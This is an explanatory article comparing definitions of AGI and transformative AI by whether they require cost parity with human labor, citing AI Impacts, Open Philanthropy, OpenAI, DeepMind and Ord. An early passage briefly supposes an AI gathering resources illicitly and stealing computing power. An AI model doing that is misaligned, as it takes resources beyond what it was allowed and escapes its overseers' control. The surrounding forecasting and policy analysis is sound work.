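# Cost parity with human labor as a condition in definitions of AGI and transformative AI

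## What a cost condition is and which definitions have one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most or all cognitive work. Some authors count a system as AGI only if it does the work for about what a human would cost, or less. This requirement is a *cost condition*. Other authors consider only what the system can do. *Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run prospects of AI, describes a machine that can do everything a human can but costs ten billion dollars a year to run. This machine would fail a definition with a cost condition but could meet one based only on capability.

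A machine that can do a human's job but costs 10 billion dollars a year to run is AGI if the definition considers only ability. No employer would use it in place of a human who earns 100,000 dollars a year, because it costs as much as 100,000 such workers. Its existence would still be major news. Governments would react, rival laboratories would learn that such a machine is possible, and engineers would start trying to reduce its cost.

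AI Impacts distinguishes two common uses of "human-level" without choosing between them. Under an *any-cost definition*, AI can reproduce a human at any cost and speed. Under a *human-cost definition*, AI can replace a human because it is as cheap and can be used in the same situations. According to AI Impacts, the any-cost definition matters for how people will respond to human-level AI and for whether such an AI would gather resources illicitly and do damage. Running costs would constrain an AI less if it stole its computing power. AI Impacts considers the human-cost definition relevant to the replacement of workers, very fast economic growth, and the scenario in which AI speeds up AI research by legitimate means, leading to runaway progress.

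Katja Grace of AI Impacts drew the same distinction in September 2014, when she opened the weekly *Superintelligence Reading Group* on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. She called it one big ambiguity in the term "human-level" and thought the two meanings differed most in their immediate social implications. A few months later, in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, Grace (2015) added that the any-cost machine could plausibly arrive years before the human-cost one, and should arguably be much less exciting economically. She wrote that people often imagine the two arriving together, apparently because they have never distinguished them, and left readers to decide whether the two deserve different names.

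### How far apart the two can be

A model in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) allows the gap to be put in symbols. Write $c(t)$ for the cost of having AGI do one unit of labor at time $t$, and $w$ for the wage a human gets for the same unit. The model starts with $c(0) > w$, so that AGI is dearer than a worker at the outset, and assumes that $c$ falls as capability grows. Cost parity comes at the first time $t_p$ for which

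$$c(t_p) = w.$$

Before $t_p$ the AI may well be able to do the job, but an employer has no reason to use it. If the capability first appeared at $t_0$, the *parity lag* is $t_p - t_0$. AGI arrives at $t_0$ under a definition that allows any cost, and at $t_p$ under one that requires human cost. The falling cost is an assumption of the model, so the model cannot be used to predict the length of the lag.

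The same system might qualify as AGI under a definition with no cost condition and never qualify under one that requires cost parity with human labor. Pascual Restrepo's 2025 growth model, as *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) summarizes it, contains an AGI that can perform any human task given enough computing power, with no limit on cost. Wages in the model converge to the cost of the computation that would replicate human work. The 2025 note drops Restrepo's assumption that all types of task cost the same to automate. Perception, movement and handling objects come easily to people but often take enormous amounts of computation, while mathematics and logic take relatively little, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. If the physical work that an economy cannot do without takes enough computation, and the supply of computing power has a ceiling, people can go on doing that work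 indefinitely because the AGI never reaches cost parity on it.

AI Impacts tried to estimate the lag between human-level performance and cost parity but gave up. Few existing applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which suggests a short lag. But some do, and an early human-level system might be slow as well as expensive. A system that costs 1,000 times as much per hour as a human and works at a tenth of the speed would cost 10,000 times as much per task.

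### Training cost and inference cost

The ten billion dollars in AI Impacts' example is a running cost. Before that comes a large *training cost*, which is what the developer spends to produce the model. It stays the same however many tasks the model performs. *Inference cost* is the cost of running the finished model on a task, and it recurs with every task.

How much the difference matters depends on volume. Suppose training costs one billion dollars, inference costs ten dollars a task, and a human charges 100 dollars for the same task. On inference cost alone the AI beats the human from the first task. With training spread over the work, the cost per task is

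$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{N} + 10$$

dollars for $N$ tasks. Over a million tasks that comes to 1,010 dollars each, ten times the human price. Over a billion tasks it comes to 11 dollars. The lines cross at about 11 million tasks. So two people can agree on every figure and still disagree about whether this system has reached parity, because one of them has left training out.

*Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) requires that the AI be quick and affordable to train, and that it then do its tasks at roughly human cost or less. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a grant-maker that has funded a good deal of work on AI risk.

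Both kinds of cost clause need a standard of quality. AI Impacts imagines an AI that replaces every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply, and asks whether that counts as human-level. Grace's reading-group post gives a historical example. Almost everyone once worked on farms, and machines took over most of that work. Nobody wants to call farm machinery human-level AI, though it was cheaper than human labor. Cost parity therefore means doing a given piece of work, to the required standard, for what a human would be paid to do it.

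Cost parity also differs from adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, separates three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Widely used products and workflows then incorporate it, and finally it measurably affects productivity, labor markets or security. The gaps between stages can be long. Productivity gains from electricity reached American manufacturing as a whole two to four decades after the first factories adopted it, though the RAND team doubts that software will take so long. A human-cost definition falls between the first and second stages because it requires an affordable price but does not require that anyone buy the system.

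### The definitions from 2014 to 2026

The oldest use of the term AGI had no cost condition. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) traces the term to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, who applied it to systems usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

The first widely cited survey definition also has no cost condition. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016), a short version of which appeared in 2014, reports a poll of AI experts from 2012 and 2013. It asked when *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) would exist, meaning a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Of the 549 people invited, 170 answered, and the median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040. Müller and Bostrom wanted a test of behavior, and they coined a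 new term to avoid both "human-level", which tends to put experts off, and any association with a particular school. Even so, one expert replied that he or she could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained whether "most" referred to most professions or to the professions that most working people have. Both doubts concern the human side of the comparison. The definition does not limit what the AI may cost, so the ten-billion-dollar machine would meet it.

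The name HLMI then outlived its definition. The AI Impacts expert surveys, which began in 2016, kept the term, raised the bar from most professions to every task, and added that the machines must work more cheaply than people. Sarma and colleagues show how easily the two versions run together. Their catalogue of definitions has Müller and Bostrom's wording for HLMI, and a later chapter attaches that same wording to the results of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, whose median date for HLMI was 2047. A reader would conclude that experts expect machines as good as a typical worker in most jobs by 2047. The respondents were dating something a good deal harder, and might have put the easier milestone earlier. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text, and the researchers checked it. A human could have made the same slip, given one abbreviation with two meanings.)

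*Transformative AI* (TAI) is instead defined by its effects. Karnofsky (2016), writing for Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used the term for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Only one of the three descriptions in his more detailed version has a cost clause. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, prefer the term to AGI because AI could change society enormously without human-level abilities. Cost still seems to matter indirectly, since a machine that nobody can afford to run will usually change very little. But Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that nuclear weapons transformed warfare and international relations without spreading through the economy as electricity did. A very expensive machine that solved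 one military or scientific problem could also be transformative without being widely used.

The table also includes the definition Davidson used in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* to estimate the odds of AGI from the history of research effort alone. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares the definitions of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and adds a test from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues modeled their 2025 definition on human intelligence testing. The most recent definition comes from *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a paper on how to share the gains if machines take over human labor.

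| Author | Year | What the definition measures | Cost clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom (HLMI) | 2014 | Competence in most professions | No |
| Karnofsky (TAI, general) | 2016 | Size of the change in society | No |
| Karnofsky (TAI, jobs and wages) | 2016 | Share of the world's jobs or wages | Yes |
| AI Impacts surveys (HLMI) | 2016 onward | Performance on every task, unaided | Yes |
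| OpenAI (AGI) | 2018 | Performance in most paid work | No |
| Dafoe (TAI) | 2018 | Change in welfare, wealth or power | No |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (TAI) | 2019 | Irreversible change, at three levels | No |
| Davidson (AGI) | 2021 | Performance on nearly all cognitive tasks | Yes |
| Schukraft and Favaloro (AGI) | 2023 | Performance on tasks of economic or strategic value | Yes |
| Morris and colleagues (AGI) | 2023 | Depth of performance and breadth of skills | No |
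| Restrepo (AGI) | 2025 | Ability to do any task, given enough computing | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (AGI) | 2025 | Cognitive profile of an educated adult | No |
| Google DeepMind (AGI) | 2025 | Capability on most cognitive tasks | No |
| Microsoft (AGI) | 2025 | Performance on all tasks | No |
| Mann (TAI) | 2025 | "Economic Turing Test" passes, weighted by money | No |
| Sarma and colleagues (AGI) | 2026 | Performance in most paid work | No |
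| *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (TAI) | 2026 | Performance on every paid task | No |

All four definitions with a cost condition come from two organizations, Open Philanthropy and AI Impacts, which both wanted to use them for forecasting. The AI companies' definitions have no cost condition. The list has only seventeen entries, so this pattern might not hold in a longer one.

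### What a definition has to settle

These choices can change whether a given system counts as AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks and tested it against five families of definition. The claim held only under the performance-based family. Under the economic family, which concerns replacing labor, the answer was indeterminate because there was not enough evidence that AI was replacing workers. He did all the scoring himself and says that others still need to repeat it, but the method does show what definitions leave unspecified. OpenAI's charter, for example, does not specify the boundaries of occupation, quality, supervision, cost or time.

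Someone writing a definition has to start with its purpose, because a trigger for safety measures and a forecast of wages may need opposite answers on whether the ten-billion-dollar machine counts. A cost condition also needs a *human baseline* that specifies whose pay is being compared and for which tasks. AI can reach parity with a surgeon in Boston long before it reaches parity with a clerk in Manila, even if it costs the same per hour in both places.

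A cost condition also needs to specify whether the AI's cost includes training and the wages of the people who check its output. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the costs of automation and checking as separate curves. The cost of automation falls exponentially as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while human time limits how far the cost of checking can fall. Under this model, a system could become almost free to run but remain expensive to use because people still have to check its output.

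Wages and AI prices both change, so the definition also needs a date. Without one, it is unclear whether a system that is too expensive this year would qualify later if AI prices fell or wages rose but its abilities stayed the same.

Aguilera Briones proposes that every definition include a record of who wrote it, who gains if a system is judged to meet it, who certifies the result, who can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. He acknowledges that someone who stands to gain can still be right. This conflict of interest matters more with a cost condition, because the developer making the claim will often be the only one who knows what the system costs to run.

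## Matching the condition to the purpose

A system meets Karnofsky's detailed definition of transformative AI, which has only one cost clause, if it fits any one of three descriptions:

- It could do everything that human scientists do, without human help, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.
- It could do, unaided, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages, for costs "in the same range" as employing people.
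- It is a surveillance system, an autonomous weapon or some other AI technology that itself becomes the main driver of such a change.

Karnofsky does not say why only the jobs description limits cost, but the wording suggests a reason. The descriptions of the scientist and the weapon require a result. A weapon that costs more than any army can pay won't drive a revolution, so it doesn't meet its description even without a clause about price. The jobs description requires only an ability. Without a limit on cost, the ten-billion-dollar machine from AI Impacts' example would meet it even if everyone kept their job.

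Nobody can check in advance whether an AI meets a definition that requires a result. An observer in the year an AI scientist appears cannot know which technology people will later credit with a revolution. The observer could at least test whether an AI meets the jobs description at the time.

The pattern also fits Karnofsky's reasoning less well in two places. He expects that AI able to do all the work of scientists would dramatically accelerate research. That would take the work of a great many scientists, so it depends on price. An AI scientist that cost as much as a thousand human ones would add only one scientist to the millions already at work. His example of a leap in surveillance is AI that reduces the labor needed to interpret large amounts of data, which is a form of labor replacement. A state that had to pay more for the AI than for a human analyst would have little reason to watch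 more people. In both cases, an unaffordable system would still fail to qualify because it wouldn't produce the required result, but predicting whether that result is likely requires considering cost.

Open Philanthropy later found that most people misunderstood how large a change it had in mind. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. He does not mention cost, but a cost condition would add little, because a machine that changed the world that much would have done either an enormous amount of work at a price people could pay or a few things with extraordinary consequences.

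That suggests that a definition should include a cost condition only when the effect of interest requires the AI to do a great deal of work, rather than just a few runs. This rule works well for some uses of a definition but needs revision for others.

### Replacing workers and speeding up growth

Leaving training costs aside, an employer loses money on every task that an AI does for more than a worker's pay, so giving the AI more work increases the loss. Price has held back automation before. *Nvidia VP Says AI Costs ‘Far’ More Than Human Employees* (Shibu, 2026) cites a 2024 MIT study that found automation economically viable in only about 23% of jobs. That figure is two years old, so it can't be used to judge current prices.

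Expensive systems are also limited in number, because each copy uses more chips. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers the case where developers improve a model mainly by letting it compute for longer on each request. If each request takes 100 times as much computing power, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks when the model is first ready. Ord thinks human-level systems may even cost more at first than the people they match.

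Very fast growth would have trouble starting during that period. In the feedback loop that Ord describes, AI does work for much less than a human would charge, and its owner spends the large profit on chips that run more copies. An AI that costs more than the worker it matches would not produce that profit.

According to *Pathways to AGI*, Ben Mann would say that transformative AI had arrived once AI passed his "Economic Turing Test" for 50% of "money-weighted" jobs. This threshold is close to Karnofsky's half of world wages, but it has no stated limit on price. If employers decide whether AI passes by choosing whom to hire, price will probably affect their decision anyway. If judges look only at the quality of the work, AI could pass for half of the world's payroll even if it were too expensive to replace anyone.

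### Single acts and single discoveries

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an essay for the contest that Schukraft and Favaloro announced, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argue that cost is irrelevant to some dangers. They divide existential threats from AI into two groups. The first consists of single exceptional feats, such as a superintelligent system designing a virus or nanorobots that kill everyone. The second consists of ordinary tasks that AI does in enormous numbers, until machines have taken over human labor or human life generally. Designing the virus is not economically useful work, so it does not matter how many useful tasks the AI can perform. It also has to happen only once, so its price does not matter either. But AI can take over ordinary tasks only if it is cheap and running everywhere.

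The contest shows what can go wrong when a definition doesn't fit its purpose. Its organizers wrote that they were really interested in the existential threat from advanced AI, yet their definition of AGI had a cost clause. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concluded that the judges must be worried about aggregate effects, and they limited their estimate of less than 1% to AI that is already cheap and deployed at scale. They exclude, for example, an AI with human-level intelligence that advises governments and writes well-cited papers but needs outsized computing power to run. A reader who fears a single act by such an AI therefore learns very little from the estimate. The organizers also invited entries on related concepts, so they may not have meant to leave such acts out.

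The claim that cost is irrelevant is a little too strong. Suppose an act takes $n$ attempts at $C$ dollars each. Anyone with a budget $B$ can afford it if

$$nC \le B.$$

A human worker's wage does not appear here, so parity with human labor doesn't show whether the act is possible. The cost $C$ determines who could do it. Only governments and the largest companies could pay ten billion dollars, but thousands of organizations could pay ten million.

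Ord gives model theft as an example. A thief still has to pay to run the model, which makes theft less attractive to someone who wants to use it on a large scale. Someone who needs only a few answers, such as information for getting hold of chemical or biological weapons, can afford to run it. That person can also take a weaker model and let it compute far longer. Ord considers increases in computing of up to 100,000 times on a small share of tasks, which could raise a model to the level of a new generation. However, current methods often reach a plateau that more computing can't overcome.

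Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are also discussing feats generally beyond human ability. If people could do the same thing for a fiftieth of the price, anyone who wanted it done could hire them, and the expensive AI would help only where people are too slow, might tell others, or refuse. Refusal matters a great deal for catastrophic acts, because most scientists who could help would not. The gap between a human-level and a superhuman system may also be small in practice. AI Impacts points out that a machine at least as good as a human at every skill would be much better at many of them.

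A decisive discovery, like a single act, only has to happen once. If an AI spent a billion dollars finding a cheap way to make fuel from sunlight, the billion dollars would be a research expense shared among everyone who bought the fuel, and the fuel's price would determine how widely it was used. Karnofsky's scientist fits this case as long as the revolution comes from one technology or a few. If the AI is supposed to speed up science in general, it has to do research in bulk, and the cost of running it matters again.

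### Warnings and safety rules

Ord's analysis gives regulators a reason to adopt the any-cost reading, which AI Impacts assigns to questions about how people will respond. If the first human-level systems cost more than people, policymakers could see them demonstrated and researchers could study their safety before the systems transform society. That is the best time to have them, because they can be studied before they do much damage. A government whose rules take effect only at cost parity would miss that whole period.

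Ord also describes a weakness in rules that single out models by the computing power used to train them. The European Union's AI Act sets such a threshold at $10^{25}$ operations. A model trained with $10^{24}$ might perform like one trained with $10^{27}$ if it used 10,000 times as much computing on each task. As one remedy, he considers testing models with large inference budgets. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to take inference into account. Testing with large budgets comes close to an any-cost definition, except that the budgets are still limited.

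The warning period could pass unnoticed, because a developer might keep an expensive system to itself and use its output to train a better and cheaper model. Ord thinks companies could substantially raise the intelligence of their leading models this way without outsiders knowing. In that case, a definition that counts capability at any cost is right in principle, but only the developer can apply it unless the developer has to disclose what its systems can do.

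### Research inside an AI lab

The right cost condition is less clear for AI research. AI Impacts uses the human-cost reading for runaway progress through legitimate AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) do the same in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, where they call research automatable when AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers "at an equal cost". But a lab that cannot find enough good researchers might be willing to pay far more than a human salary for an AI researcher.

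Whether a lab would use an AI that costs more than a human researcher depends on whether it can hire more researchers. If a researcher costs one million dollars a year and more are available, the lab will keep hiring until one more would add only about a million dollars of value, and it won't pay three million for an AI that does the same work. If nobody is left to hire, the last researcher may be worth five million dollars to the lab, and it will pay up to that for an AI of the same ability. But competing labs will also bid for the same people, which raises salaries and makes the AI cheaper relative to human labor even though the AI itself hasn't changed.

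Companies sometimes pay more for a machine than for a person. AI Impacts gives the example of a microscope, which might be "super-human" in that sense. A lab might also pay more for an AI researcher than for a human one if the AI could do something that no number of human researchers could.

There is little public evidence that labs already pay such premiums. Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026) quotes Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at Nvidia, as saying that computing costs his team far more than its employees do. The quotation does not separate the cost of AI that does research from the cost of experiments that people run, and experiments could account for nearly all of the total. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and another that researchers' salaries made up only about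 a third of the cost of training models. On those figures, other costs exceeded researchers' pay before AI agents did much research. Data on what labs spend to run AI researchers would settle the matter, but Cunningham and colleagues found none that was public.

Even a lab with plenty of money has a limited supply of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the total research labor of a lab as

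$$L = H + \frac{AK}{c}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of human researchers, $K$ is the computing power available for running models, $A$ measures how efficient the lab's algorithms are, and $c$ is the computing power that one AI researcher uses. The fraction is the number of AI researchers the lab can run, so doubling $c$ halves that number. A lab may be willing to pay 50 human salaries for an AI researcher and still have only enough computing power to run a few.

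More researchers may also be of little use if there are no chips on which to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this by using the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above one, extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power, but if it is below one, the scarcity eventually holds research back no matter how many researchers there are.

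Their basic model gave 2.58. A variant based on the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the scale of its largest models gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory and which they treat as zero. They had only 27 observations and assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They do not claim to know which model is right. If the low figure is closer to the truth, a lab that is short of chips for experiments would pay very little for another AI researcher, however good.

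Whitfill and Wu's model conflicts with AI Impacts on one point. Their conditions for better algorithms to lead to still better ones at an explosive rate depend on the elasticity, on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and on how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel, but not on the cost per copy, $c$. As $A$ rises, the same chips can run more copies, so a high $c$ delays the explosion but does not prevent it if those conditions hold.

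Cunningham and colleagues' definition of *self-sustaining acceleration* likewise has no cost clause. It requires AI systems to be enough to speed up progress without growth in outside inputs such as staff and training chips. They calculate that this requires each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results, to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the current figure at 9% and think it has been rising. AI that helps human researchers contributes to that figure even if it could not replace them for the same money.

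AI Impacts is roughly right about timing, since a lab cannot run many expensive copies at first. But a salary is a poor measure for someone worried about runaway progress. A better one is how much research labor a lab's chips can supply and how much that labor speeds up its research.

### An AI scientist at 50 times the cost

Suppose a human scientist costs $200,000 a year, and an AI with the same equipment does work of the same quality for $10 million per scientist-year. The project sizes below are invented to show the arithmetic.

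| Use of the definition | What the price means | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the replacement of scientists | 10 trillion dollars a year to replace a million people who cost 200 billion | No |
| Forecasting very fast growth | A loss on nearly every task that a person could do | No |
| Assessing the risk of a catastrophic act | 500 million dollars for 50 scientist-years | Yes, for those who can pay |
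| Anticipating one decisive discovery | 2 billion dollars for 200 scientist-years, against 40 million for people | Only if people are too few or too slow |
| Triggering safety rules | 10 million dollars for a year of tests | Yes |
| Forecasting a speed-up of AI research | 40 AI researchers from chips that could run 2,000 at parity | Not yet |

Many governments and a good number of companies could afford the catastrophic act, but few individuals or small groups could. A safety rule should cover this AI scientist, and a risk assessment should record its price, because a tenfold drop would let far more people afford the act.

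The discovery is the least obvious entry, because people would do the same work for 40 million dollars. An AI scientist of merely human quality would need some other advantage to justify spending two billion, and the most likely one is speed. Twenty scientists would need ten years to do 200 scientist-years of work, while twenty AI copies running at ten times human speed would need one. In a pandemic or a war, saving nine years could easily be worth two billion dollars. Ord cites an estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI systems work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. Ord adds that systems that reach human level by computing longer on each task may lose that advantage and could even be slower than people.

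Suppose the AI lab has 1,000 human researchers. At cost parity, its chips could run AI equivalent to another 2,000, tripling its research labor. If the AI cost 50 times as much as human researchers, the same chips would add the equivalent of only 40, or 4%. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a 4% increase in labor raises the rate of algorithmic progress by less than 4% because the lab has no additional chips for experiments. The lab might well pay for those 40 if they could do work its staff cannot, but nobody outside would notice a change in the pace of AI.

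### The case for always requiring parity

A definition with no limit on cost is hard to make precise. Given unlimited computing power, a program could try every possible answer to any question whose answer it can check, and few people would call that intelligence. A definition therefore needs a limit that rules out brute force, and human pay has the advantage that people already accept it as the price of the same work. Without a limit, a company could also spend a million dollars on each of a hundred tasks, publish the successes and announce AGI, even though no customer could afford to use the system.

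These are good reasons for having some cost limit, but the limit need not be parity. A definition can require that the system has done the work within a stated budget that the developer discloses. Brute force would fail that test on any hard problem because the search would exhaust the budget. A staged claim would be public along with its price, so readers could judge it. Requiring parity everywhere would also leave a safety regulator with no basis for acting in the most dangerous case. A system that could design a pathogen for 500 million dollars would not count until it cost no more than human scientists, even though those scientists refuse to do the work.

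### The case for never requiring it

The argument against any cost condition is that price depends on much besides the AI. If chip rents doubled, a system that had just reached parity would no longer count as AGI, even though its abilities had not changed. Outsiders can also observe what a system does more easily than they can learn what it costs its developer. Once a capability exists at any price, its owner may be able to use it to make a cheap version.

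Ord's example of this is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go from the AI company DeepMind. Its model guessed at good moves, and a search procedure ran the model thousands of times to find better ones. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the moves the search had found, and repeated this cycle for 40 days. With the search, the finished program had a rating of 5,185, against the low 3,000s for the best human players. The model alone cost a small fraction as much to run and still reached 3,055, which is professional level. Anyone who had dismissed the version with search as too expensive would have overlooked the system that made the cheaper one possible.

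The example also shows why cost still matters. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself. An expensive system has to do a great deal of work before a cheap one can learn from it, so if each run is very expensive, training the cheap system will be too. Ord points out that labs have so far not succeeded with this kind of repeated cycle for language models, and he thinks it is unclear whether they will. AI may never reach cost parity for physical work, as in the variation on Restrepo's model.

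Leaving cost out also misleads the many people who read "AGI" as a statement about jobs. A labor ministry that began paying for mass retraining when the ten-billion-dollar machine appeared could be years early, and might train people for work the machine would later take. A safety regulator that waited for cost parity would be late by the same number of years. A document that has to serve both can set two thresholds, with safety rules taking effect when a system first does the work within a stated budget and labor measures taking effect when it does the work at human cost.

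## Definitions that leave cost out

Most of the best-known definitions of AGI have no cost clause, but some would still exclude a system that nobody could afford to use. A convenient test case is AI Impacts' ten-billion-dollar machine, which costs about $1.14 million an hour when run around the clock. If we round that down to a million and assume the machine does nearly all cognitive work better than 99% of the people skilled at it, price is the main reason to doubt that it is AGI.

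### OpenAI's charter and its later wordings

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI does not explain there why it chose this wording, how to measure performance, or which humans the systems have to outperform.

Whether AGI has to be affordable affects one promise in OpenAI's charter. If a project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. Suppose such a project is two years from a system that costs a million dollars an hour and ten years from one that costs the same as human labor. If AGI has to be affordable, OpenAI could go on competing for another eight years. The company made the promise because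 it feared a late race with too little time for safety precautions. A race to make a working system cheaper could easily leave too little time as well, which is a reason to count the expensive system as AGI.

OpenAI's web page *Our vision for the future of AGI*, online in April 2024, also describes AGI in looser terms, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This wording doesn't mention work or economic value, and the million-dollar machine would easily meet it.

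OpenAI's most recent statement of its aims, Altman's *Our principles* (2026), repeats the mission but does not define AGI. Altman mentions cost only as something to bring down. He writes that sharing prosperity widely will require a great deal of AI infrastructure and new technology to make that infrastructure much cheaper. He therefore treats affordability as a goal to pursue alongside AGI, which is weak evidence that OpenAI does not consider it part of what AGI means. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) compared *Our principles* with the 2018 charter and found less emphasis on AGI in the newer document. The article paraphrases the charter as saying that AGI surpasses humans "in many aspects", a far lower bar than surpassing them at most economically valuable work.

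Several definitions of AGI are in circulation, so a claim to have reached it means little unless the speaker says which one they are using. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's new model Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Readers will take this as a claim about most of the world's paid work if they have the 2018 charter in mind, or about intelligence if they have the looser wording in mind.

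### Whether "economically valuable work" hides a cost condition

The charter definition can be read as a claim about value for money. Suppose a lawyer charges 3,000 dollars for a brief that is worth 4,000 to the client. The machine writes a better one in an hour, worth 10,000 dollars, and the client pays a million for it. The client is 990,000 dollars worse off, so it would be odd to say that the machine had outperformed the lawyer at economically valuable work. Write $v_A$ and $v_H$ for the value of the AI's work and the human's, $c$ for the AI's cost and $w$ for the human's pay. On the value-for-money reading, the AI outperforms the human if

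$$v_A - c > v_H - w.$$

This is a cost condition, but it differs from cost parity because better work can make up for a higher price. If the machine's brief were worth 10,000 dollars and cost 6,000, the client would gain 4,000 dollars from it, compared with 1,000 from a lawyer's brief worth 4,000 that cost 3,000. An AI brief worth 2,500 dollars that cost 2,000 would be cheaper than the lawyer's, but the client would gain only 500 dollars from it.

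The other reading is about results only, and requires just

$$v_A > v_H.$$

In this definition, "economically valuable" specifies which work counts, and a machine outperforms people if it does that work better. People use "outperform" this way about games. *Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris and colleagues, puts the chess computer Deep Blue in its second-highest performance level, and the rating does not depend on what Deep Blue cost to build or run.

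The results-only reading fits the text better, because "economically valuable" describes the work and OpenAI mentions neither prices nor wages. It also fits the company's looser wording and the purpose of its promise to stop competing. The best argument for the value-for-money reading is that a company uninterested in economic effects would be unlikely to define AGI by economic value. The reported contract with Microsoft also supports that reading, since it ties AGI to profit, which is what remains after costs.

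Morris and colleagues suggest another way price could enter a definition of AGI. They think defining AGI by economic value implies a need for deployment, because nobody gains the value until the system does the work. They list legal, ethical and social reasons why a capable system might never realize its value, and price is an obvious addition to that list. But a definition can require the ability to do valuable work without requiring that anyone benefit from it yet.

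The charter also leaves unclear whether physical work counts. If it does, a machine that does only cognitive work might not qualify as AGI, however little it costs. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not mean to include robotics, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence of what the company meant when it wrote the charter three years earlier. Anyone who borrows OpenAI's wording can at least settle the question of price by adding "at any cost" or "at no more than human cost".

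### Potential rather than deployment

Google DeepMind's levels are more explicit than the charter. Morris and colleagues call a system "Competent AGI" if it performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" the 99th, and the top level requires outperforming everyone. They place OpenAI's definition at the Exceptional AGI level, and the million-dollar machine belongs there too.

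"Levels of AGI" sets out six principles for a good definition, and the one that bears on cost is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". Under this principle, a system that has demonstrated the required tasks at the required level is AGI, whether or not anyone has released it. A definition should therefore depend on whether a system can substitute for labor, not on how much labor it has replaced. Morris and colleagues argue that a deployment requirement would add hurdles unrelated to the technology, such as laws, social attitudes and safety concerns.

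"Levels of AGI" requires a system to demonstrate its abilities but not to be deployed, because deployment faces non-technical hurdles such as legal and social considerations. The paper doesn't list cost among these hurdles, and cost doesn't fit neatly there. A ban on AI doctors has no bearing on what the AI can do, but a high running cost partly reflects how efficient the system is. Still, a system that costs more than human labor can count as AGI under this definition, since a demonstration is enough.

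Another part of the paper implies that cost should count. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as Expert in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most people found it too hard to write prompts that got its best work. They conclude that benchmarks should approximate deployed rather than idealized performance. If an awkward interface can lower a system's practical level, a price of a million dollars an hour should lower it much further, because hardly anyone could use the system. The paper does not resolve this conflict. The simplest fix is to report two levels, one for what the system can do with a stated budget and one for what ordinary users get.

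Testing whether a system meets a definition with no cost limit can also be expensive. Morris and colleagues want a broad benchmark of realistic tasks, some of them open-ended, with testers adding new ones over time. If the system costs a million dollars an hour to run, a thousand tasks that each take it eight hours would cost eight billion dollars. A hundred one-hour tasks would cost 100 million dollars but provide much weaker evidence of breadth. A developer could therefore have a system that meets the definition and be unable to prove it.

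Google researchers have since moved toward testing mental abilities directly. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) follows up on the earlier levels of AGI with a cognitive framework. It argues that when measurement is weak, policymakers cannot tell which claims underestimate AI and which are hype.

### Intelligence apart from the economy

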